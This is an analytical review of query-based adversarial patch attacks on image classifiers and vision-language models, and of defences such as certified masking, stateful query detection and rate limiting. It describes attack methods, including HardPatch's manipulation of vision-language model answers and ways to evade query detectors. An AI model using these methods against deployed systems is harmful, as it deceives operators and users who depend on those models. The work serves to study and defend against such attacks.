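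Across all 1,806 pairs of traffic signs, the finished attacks produced the target label in 77.8% of simulated views on average. The masks covered 16.6% of the image, and each attack took about 126,000 queries. GRAPHITE's lowest-query setting, which uses one simulated view and a random order of squares, averaged 572 queries, about 1/220 as many, but its attacks worked in only 19.9% of views.

DevoPatch's patches may well have the same weakness as the lower-query version. Its search stops when it can't find a smaller rectangle that keeps the label, so the final patch is likely to be close to failing. Chen and colleagues don't report printing any of the patches.

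GRAPHITE can work almost as well with fewer queries. When Feng and colleagues removed squares in random order instead of ranking them, still with 100 views, the average fell to 62,100 queries. $R$ dropped from 77.8% to 76.4%, and the mask grew from 16.6% to 17.2% of the image. Adding simulated views to an existing label-only attack worked far worse. On a smaller set of 90 pairs, it took about 1.96 million queries per successful attack and changed 59% of the image.

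Feng and colleagues write that GRAPHITE found attacks for all 1,806 pairs, but three of the 90 pairs whose results they list have an $R$ of 0%. One is the attempt to turn a "yield" sign into a stop sign, which failed even though the mask covered the entire sign. GRAPHITE keeps the patch within the victim sign, and the stop sign's full octagon doesn't fit inside the yield sign's triangle. Feng and colleagues suggest shrinking the target picture to fit. When they let the patch extend beyond the sign, the average $R$ rose to 86.7% and the mask shrank to 14.4%.

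For the physical tests, they put printed stickers on a real stop sign 30 inches wide. They photographed it from 14 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 45°, and took five pictures at each. They did this indoors with the lights off and on, and outdoors. They also filmed the sign from a car driving towards it and tested every tenth frame. A separate program usually found the sign in each picture and cropped it for the classifier. The table shows how often the classifier returned the target label.

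| Target label | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | From the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% |

The classifier recognised the same stop sign without stickers at least 95.7% of the time in each kind of light, so the stickers caused nearly all of these errors.

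Feng and colleagues present the speed-limit and pedestrian attacks as their main physical result and put a third attack, "turn left ahead", in an appendix. The two main attacks succeeded in 399 of 420 photographs, or 95%. Including the third attack's 210 photographs lowers the rate to 477 of 630, or 76%. With only three attacks on a single sign, neither figure is a good estimate for traffic signs in general.

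The simulation did not predict this failure. "Turn left ahead" scored 80% in simulated views, slightly more than "pedestrians". Feng and colleagues trace the problem to a blue area of the sticker. They simulate changes of light by raising each colour value $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power $\gamma$. Because $0^\gamma$ is always 0 and $1^\gamma$ is always 1, pure blue (0, 0, 1) stays the same in every simulated view. In reality, the printer reproduced blue poorly and sunlight changed it further. Darkening the outdoor photographs on a computer raised the success rate from 0% to 52.9%. For the frames from the car, darkening them and raising their contrast increased the rate from 19% to 47.6%.

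So a high simulated score is good evidence only if the simulation includes the changes that matter. Distance and angle were fairly easy to model with geometry. Ink and sunlight were harder, and a search that tries many colours can choose one that the simulation models badly.

Feng and colleagues also tried GRAPHITE on OpenALPR, a program that reads licence plates. They aimed for any wrong reading, and they printed stickers for the frame around the plate, leaving the characters uncovered. In 40 photographs of each of two expired plates, OpenALPR misread the first plate 82.5% of the time and the second 67.5%. The average error was 3.2 characters on the first plate and 1.2 on the second, counting insertions, deletions and replacements. OpenALPR returns confidence values, but the attack ignored them.

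In all these tests, the attacker searched by sending digital images straight to the model, and only the finished attack was physical. Someone who could show pictures to a car's camera but couldn't feed files into its software would have to print or display each trial, which would hardly be practical for 126,000 trials. An attacker with their own copy of the device might avoid this by connecting to its software directly.

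### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in text. HardPatch (Ai and colleagues, *Pattern Recognition*, first published online in June 2026) attacks such models using only the text of their answers.

HardPatch divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and blacks out each of the 49 tiles in turn. It uses CLIP, a separate model, to convert each answer and the answer to the original picture into text embeddings. The further apart the two embeddings are, the more sensitive HardPatch considers the tile.

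The attack then adds random noise $\delta$ to the most sensitive tile. In each step it tries $K$ small changes $\Delta_k$ and updates the noise by

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\frac{v}{\|v\|_2},\qquad v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varphi_k\,\Delta_k$$

In a targeted attack, $\varphi_k$ is 1 if the change moves the answer closer to the attacker's chosen text and 0 if it doesn't. In an untargeted attack, it is 1 if the change moves the answer away from the original one. The noise therefore moves in the average direction of the changes that helped. If one tile isn't enough, HardPatch goes on to the next, up to four tiles, or about 8% of the picture. It stops when the answer's similarity to the chosen text exceeds 0.8 or, in untargeted attacks, when its similarity to the original answer falls below 0.6.

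The similarity lets the attacker follow a gradual change in the answer, such as from "a dog on a beach" to "an animal near water", then to "an unclear picture". The attack also differs from the usual hard-label patch attack because it limits the noise, to 16 out of 255 for each colour value in most experiments. Ai and colleagues describe replacing the tiles with noise, but with this limit the attack in effect adds faint noise to the original pixels, whereas an ordinary sticker would cover them completely. They tested the attack only on digital images.

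Most results are text similarities instead of success rates. When the attack aimed for the answer "Unknown", the average similarity to that answer on four open models ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the model, dataset and task. The answers to unaltered pictures already scored between 0.37 and 0.52, so the useful part of the scale is narrower than 0 to 1. In untargeted attacks, the similarity to the original answer fell to between 0.49 and 0.60. The answers moved in the intended direction, but these averages don't give the share of pictures on which a person would judge the answer wrong.

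A control experiment shows that hiding part of the picture can't account for the effect. Blacking out the chosen tiles without adding noise left the similarity to the target text at 0.46–0.48 and the similarity to the original answer above 0.9. Both the choice and the number of tiles mattered. On the MS-COCO photographs, taking the tiles in random order lowered the similarity to the target text from 0.80–0.88 to 0.67–0.74, and using one tile instead of four lowered it to 0.63–0.68.

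On the commercial models, the average was 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5. Both averages are below the attack's threshold of 0.8, so at least some of these attacks must have ended without reaching it. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

The comparison with other attacks also has a problem. Ai and colleagues say they limited every method to changes of 8 out of 255 for fairness. But HardPatch's six scores in that table match the averages of its scores in the main results to three decimal places. Most experiments used a limit of 16, so HardPatch may have been allowed changes twice as large as the other attacks were. It's also possible that the main results used a limit of 8 and Ai and colleagues didn't report it.

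The stated number of queries is harder to explain. Ai and colleagues give 150 queries in one table and 100 to 300 in another, but their settings are $K=200$ changes per step and 100 steps per tile. As printed, the algorithm checks whether to stop only after finishing a tile. Even an attack that succeeds with the first tile would need at least

$$49+200\times 100=20{,}049$$

queries, and one that uses all four tiles would need more than 80,000. Three hundred queries would cover the ranking of the tiles and a single step on the first one. The times don't agree either, with 2.4 minutes per attack in one table and 3 to 10 seconds in another.

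The experiments may have used far fewer changes or steps than the paper lists, or the query counts may be wrong. The discrepancy matters for attacks on commercial models, because 20,000 queries per picture would cost over 100 times as much as 150.

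## Which defences stop these attacks?

Certified defences can provably stop every patch up to a stated size, but only on some images, and that size is usually at most 3% of the image. DevoPatch's average ImageNet patch and HardBeat's usual patch are both larger than that. Filters and detectors had little effect on the two attacks, though several of the tests were too narrow to support firm conclusions. Monitoring for long runs of similar queries may be the best protection against DevoPatch, but nobody appears to have published a test of it.

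### Cleaning the image first

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) and Digital Watermarking (DW) try to remove a patch before the image reaches the classifier. LGS relies on the fact that patches made with gradients tend to be full of sharp colour changes. It measures how fast the colours change around each pixel and scales the result to a map $g$ with values from 0 to 1. In blocks where the average is low, it sets the map to zero. It then computes

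$$x_{\text{clean}} = x\cdot(1-\lambda g)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\lambda g$ can't exceed 1. Busy blocks therefore turn dark, while smooth ones stay as they were.

DW gets its name from methods for removing watermarks. It finds the pixels that most influence the classifier's output. If many of them lie close together, it treats the cluster as a patch and removes it.

Chen and colleagues put each filter in front of their ResNet-152 and ran DevoPatch against the whole system. Every attack succeeded, as DevoPatch's design guarantees, so patch area is the better measure of a filter's effect. With LGS, the patch area averaged 9.87% in untargeted attacks and 23.63% in targeted ones, only slightly below the 10.00% and 23.78% without a filter. With DW, the averages were the same as without a filter to two decimal places.

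Chen and colleagues suggest that the filters fail because DevoPatch's patches are pieces of natural photographs. This is plausible, since a piece of a lionfish photograph needn't have sharper edges than the picture around it. The search also adapts to the filter, because DevoPatch queries the filter and the classifier together and rejects any rectangle that stops working after filtering.

The DW result is a little suspicious, though. The average number of queries also changed by less than three, which suggests that DW hardly ever changed a label. It would help to know how often DW removed anything.

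LGS may have had a small effect. It made the model misclassify 3.1% of the images before any attack, and an untargeted attack on those images needs practically no patch. If their patch sizes are counted as zero, the average for the remaining images is $9.87/0.969 \approx 10.2\%$, slightly more than without LGS.

### Detecting a universal patch

To detect a patch, SentiNet uses a heat map to find the part of the image most responsible for the prediction and pastes it onto a set of clean images. If most of these then get the same label as the original image, the region may be a patch. An ordinary object can have the same effect, so SentiNet also fills the pasted region with a meaningless pattern and measures the model's confidence. A pattern the size of a large object hides much of the clean image and lowers the confidence, while one the size of a small patch doesn't.

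Tao and colleagues tested SentiNet on every pair of CIFAR-10 classes for which HardBeat's success rate was above 60%. Its detection accuracy averaged 50.5%, compared with 98.5% for white-box patches in the original SentiNet paper. If half of the test images were clean, 50.5% would be no better than guessing, but Tao and colleagues don't give the proportion. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the type of patch may not explain the whole gap.

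Their explanation is that HardBeat's patches have a weaker connection to the target class because the attacker can't see inside the model. HardBeat makes each patch for one class of victim, such as frogs, so a simpler explanation may be that SentiNet pasted the patches onto pictures of other classes, such as ships and horses, where they have less effect.

### Voting on narrow bands

For each image it certifies, a certified defence provides a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the outcome. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right label, from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system both labels correctly and certifies.

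Derandomised smoothing is a recovery method. It shows the classifier one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, with everything else hidden, and lets each band vote for a class. Bands that run off one side continue on the other, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 of them. A patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $m+b-1$ bands of width $b$. In each of those, the attacker may at worst take a vote from the true class $y$ and give it to a rival. If $n_j$ is the number of votes for class $j$, the label is therefore safe when

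$$n_y-\max_{j\neq y} n_j > 2(m+b-1)$$

When the bands are 25 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 56 of them, so the true class needs a lead of more than 112 votes. A patch 88 pixels wide would require a lead of more than 224 votes, which is impossible. A square that wide covers 15.4% of the image, so this version can't certify any prediction against DevoPatch's average targeted patch.

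The condition depends on the patch's width, not its area. A certificate for a width of 32 pixels also covers a full-height strip that wide, which takes up 14.3% of the image, but it doesn't cover a full-width strip 5 pixels high, which takes up 2.2%. DevoPatch can choose either shape.

ECViT uses the same kind of voting but classifies the bands with a vision transformer. The table shows DevoPatch's results against both, with undefended models for comparison.

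| Model | Clean images misclassified | Untargeted area | Targeted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, no defence | 0% | 10.00% | 23.78% |
| ResNet-50, derandomised smoothing | 10.0% | 9.80% | 22.72% |
| ViT-B, no defence | 0% | 13.84% | 25.99% |
| ECViT-B | 2.9% | 17.43% | 26.11% |

Of the four defences, only ECViT clearly increased the patch area. The untargeted patch was 26% larger than for ViT-B, the nearest undefended model, but the targeted patch was hardly larger. Chen and colleagues don't give a result for ECViT-B's network without the voting, so part of the increase may come from the network itself.

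The figure of 10.0% for derandomised smoothing is surprisingly low. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the defence classifies only 44.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly. If an ordinary model classifies 75% correctly, derandomised smoothing can be right on at most 59% of those images, so it would get at least 41% of them wrong even without an attack. Chen and colleagues may have chosen images that suited the defended model, or used a different version of the defence.

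### A larger patch doesn't refute a certificate

Researchers usually test certificates on ImageNet with squares covering 1%, 2% or 3% of the image. A 2% certificate is a proof about patches that fit inside a 32 × 32 pixel square. If a 71 × 71 pixel patch changes the label, the proof is still correct, because it doesn't cover patches that large.

To refute the certificate, an attacker would have to change a certified image's label with a patch inside the 32-pixel square. That would reveal a mistake in the proof or the code. Chen and colleagues report no such case, and readers can't identify one from their average patch areas.

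Together, the two kinds of result give limits on the smallest patch that can fool the model on a certified image. It must be larger than the certified size, and it can't be larger than the one DevoPatch found. For a typical image these limits are far apart, roughly 2% and 17% for ECViT, and nobody knows where between them the smallest patch lies.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser hides parts of the image from an ordinary classifier. It uses a set of square masks arranged so that any patch of the certified size fits completely inside at least one of them. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, set out the procedure for a grid of 6 × 6 masks:

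1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, find the majority label. Take each mask that gave a different label and add every other mask to it in turn.
3. If a mask keeps its label under all of these second masks, return that label. If none does, return the majority label.

PatchCleanser certifies a clean image only if the model classifies it correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, that takes $\binom{36}{2}+36=666$ predictions.

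Suppose an attacker adds a patch to an image that has a certificate. At least one mask covers the patch completely, so the result is the same as masking the clean image. The model therefore predicts the true label with that mask, and still does when any second mask is added. If the model predicts a wrong label with another mask, adding the mask that covers the patch changes the prediction to the true label, so PatchCleanser never returns the wrong label in step 3. If all 36 labels agree in step 1, they must agree on the true label.

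The masks have to be larger than the patch, since the defender doesn't know where it is. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and six masks per row, the spacing $s$ and the mask width $w$ are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{6}\right\rceil,\qquad w=p+s-1$$

On a 224 × 224 image, a 32-pixel patch needs masks 64 pixels wide, and two of them hide up to 16% of the picture. DevoPatch's patches on ResNet-152 average about 71 pixels wide in untargeted attacks, and two masks for a patch of that size hide up to 37%. Its targeted patches average about 110 pixels, which raises the figure to 64%. To certify an image against a patch that large, the classifier would have to recognise the object wherever the masks fell, sometimes from little more than a third of the picture, so few images could get a certificate.

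### What does HardBeat's 0.17% mean?

Tao and colleagues added HardBeat's patches to test images and then ran PatchCleanser's certification on them. Average certified accuracy was 0.17% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on SVHN. They attribute these results to the size of the masks needed to cover a 7 × 7 patch.

But the certificate is meant for clean images. On a patched image, most pairs of masks leave the patch visible. If the patch works, the model predicts the target class for those pairs and the image fails the check, even when PatchCleanser would return the right label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhou from the lead author of RLGPA) proves that this holds for the whole family of masking defences: if a patch changes the undefended model's label for a certified image, the patched copy can't be certified.

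The share of images a defence certifies can greatly understate how well it works. In one experiment, 500 CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 224 × 224 and attacked with 32-pixel patches, and the undefended model classified only 0.8% of them correctly. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified 0.2% of the patched images but classified 91.0% correctly.

But this can't be the only reason for HardBeat's 0.17%. Its average success rate on the ResNet18 was at most 39%, based on the published counts of successful pairs, so at least 61% of the patched images didn't get the target label. Nearly all of those failed the check too. Some may have failed because the patch began to work once a mask hid part of the frog. The models may also have been poor at classifying masked images in general.

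Saxena and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments support this second explanation. With normally trained models and patches covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of clean signs. A mask near the border caused an error rate of about 3% on one of the models, while a mask over the centre caused a rate of 50% to 59% because it hid the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Training the same networks on images with random pairs of masks applied raised the certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%.

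The share of patched images that the model labels correctly is a better measure of the defence. Tao and colleagues report that PatchCleanser didn't improve it in most cases. Saxena and colleagues found that with normal training, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on patched signs from 76.1% to 72.8% for one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other. After the special training, it raised accuracy from 70.0% to 80.9% and from 80.7% to 85.7%. Their patches targeted the undefended model, so an attack on the model and PatchCleanser together might do better. HardBeat has probably beaten PatchCleanser only when the models hadn't been trained for it.

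### The best certificates so far

The table shows certified recovery on ImageNet for a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the image. The figures for PatchCleanser, derandomised smoothing, Greedy Cutout and CertMask come from Lyu and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhou and colleagues. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the same figures for PatchCleanser.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
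|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing (2020) | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| ViP, band voting with a transformer (2022) | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser with a transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Greedy Cutout training (2023) | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask (2025) | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

CertMask's 75.5% would be a large improvement, but its proof has a gap. CertMask applies only one round of masks, placed so that $k$ of them cover any patch. If the labels disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority label. Suppose $k$ is 6 and the six masks that cover the patch give "dog". If a seventh mask leaves the patch visible but still gives "dog", that class appears seven times instead of six, so CertMask returns the majority label, which may be "lionfish".

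Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule recovers the label. If they count an image as certified whenever all the single-mask predictions on the clean image are correct, this guarantees detection, since at least one mask would reveal the attack. Excluding CertMask, the best figure for recovery is still the 64.9% from 2023.

MRCert has a lower figure because it can also certify an image that already contains a patch, so users can know whether to trust the label they have just received. To do this, it uses up to four masks at once. On patched ImageNet images that fooled the undefended model, it returned a correct and certified label for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches.

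Detecting a patch attack is easier than recovering the correct prediction. At one threshold setting, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certified nearly every image that the model classified correctly. Its certified accuracy was 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below the clean accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, for patches covering 2% to 2.4% of the image. But someone has to handle the warnings, which clean images can also trigger.

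*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified recovery to models that can give an image several labels. It reaches a certified average precision of 44.9% on MS-COCO photographs with patches covering 2% of the image. Multi-label models could help against DevoPatch's targeted patches, because a picture of a dog with a piece of lionfish in it could keep the label "dog". No one has published a test of this.

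On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certifies 89.1% of images against patches covering 2.4% of the picture, using a transformer trained on partly hidden pictures. HardBeat's patch covers 4.79%, so certifying images against it would need larger masks, but two of them would hide at most 24% of the picture. A defence against HardBeat therefore looks much more realistic than one against DevoPatch's targeted patches.

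### Limiting and watching the queries

A service can also make the search expensive by charging for each query. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per image, DevoPatch's full untargeted budget of 10,000 queries would cost $10 and HardBeat's 50,000 would cost $50. That won't discourage anyone who has a particular image or sign in mind. The cost matters more to someone attacking many images, because running DevoPatch's full untargeted budget on 1,000 of them would cost $10,000.

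Rate limits are more effective because they slow the attacker down. At 1,000 queries a day, DevoPatch would take 10 days to use its query budget and HardBeat would take 50. A door lock that allows five attempts rules out both searches. But HardBeat's attacks on Azure and Clarifai took only 240 queries per patch, and many ordinary customers would send more than that.

Detectors of similar queries look for the many slightly different versions of the same image that an attacker's search sends. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The service stores a compact description of each query and compares every new query with the stored ones. If the similarity passes a threshold, the service refuses the query or bans the account.

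An early version compared descriptions from a neural network, but *Blacklight* (2020) reports that it detected only a small share of the queries in an attack. Blacklight cuts each image into segments and turns each segment into a short code called a hash. It flags a new image that shares enough hashes with an earlier one. The 2023 paper reports that such defences have reduced the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

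Blacklight flagged an average of 0.2% of HardBeat's 240 queries to Clarifai, and the few flags came after the first 160. A universal attack is hard for this kind of detector to catch because it spreads its queries over different photographs. The test was also short, and Tao and colleagues don't report how many queries Blacklight would flag in a full 50,000-query search.

DevoPatch should be much easier to detect, because all of its queries for one image are identical outside the rectangle and the rectangles come from a single photograph. Chen and colleagues didn't test it against a detector, and nobody else appears to have. The published tests use image-specific attacks that spread noise over the whole picture. For example, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) test their detector on the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump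 and two score-based attacks.

One detector found up to 100% of the attack sequences, with false alarms on at most 6% of legitimate ones. The reported figures for earlier detectors are 97% and 42%. The detector first looks for similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores for them depend on one another over time, as they do when each query builds on the last answer. This reduces false alarms from sources such as security cameras, which send thousands of nearly identical pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also criticises detectors that compare queries only one by one, because legitimate queries can be unexpectedly similar.

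Even a 6% false-positive rate may be too high. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for every real attack, so banning accounts automatically would mostly punish honest customers. Attackers also adapt to detectors. Lee and colleagues report that several label-only attacks get past Blacklight, and that their own detector held up against one such adaptive attack. No detector helps if the attacker searches on their own copy of a device, because the operator never receives the queries.

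### What does hiding the scores buy?

Hiding the scores stops many existing attacks from working as published. Patch-RS, for example, became much less effective in targeted attacks. But DevoPatch doesn't need scores, so hiding them gives a service little protection against an attacker who chooses a suitable method.

Hiding the scores does force attackers to use larger patches. In targeted attacks, TPA needed to cover about 10% of the image with scores, while DevoPatch needed about 24% without them. The comparison is rough, but a human reviewer can more easily notice a patch that covers a quarter of an uploaded photograph than one that covers a tenth.

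The gain may be much smaller for universal attacks, since the universal noise of Yu and colleagues worked almost as well with labels alone. It did, however, take very many queries.

Hiding the scores can hurt honest users, who may need them to decide which results a person should check. Lee and colleagues mention truncating the scores or adding noise to them as alternatives. The operator can still use the exact scores internally, as their detector does. If a service's customers only need the label, hiding the scores has little downside and is worth doing, but I wouldn't count on it as the main defence.

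### Training on patches

Adversarial training shows a model patched images during training, together with their correct labels. In its usual form it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{M,\,\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\ell$ for its loss. The inner step searches for the patch that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the weights to resist it. The defender can use gradients for the search, but has to repeat it as the model changes, which makes the training slow.

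Nobody appears to have published results for DevoPatch or HardBeat against a model trained in this way. Tao and colleagues warn that current adversarial training can noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary images. They suggest fine-tuning a model on HardBeat patches instead, but leave the experiment to future work. For DevoPatch, the training images would contain large pieces of other photographs, some showing a whole object, so people could disagree about the correct label.

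Training on images with parts hidden takes less computation because it needs no search for patches, but it isn't a reliable substitute. Saxena and colleagues tested their specially trained networks without PatchCleanser. Compared with normal training, accuracy on patched signs was 4.1 percentage points higher for the ResNet-50 but 6.1 points lower for the smaller network.
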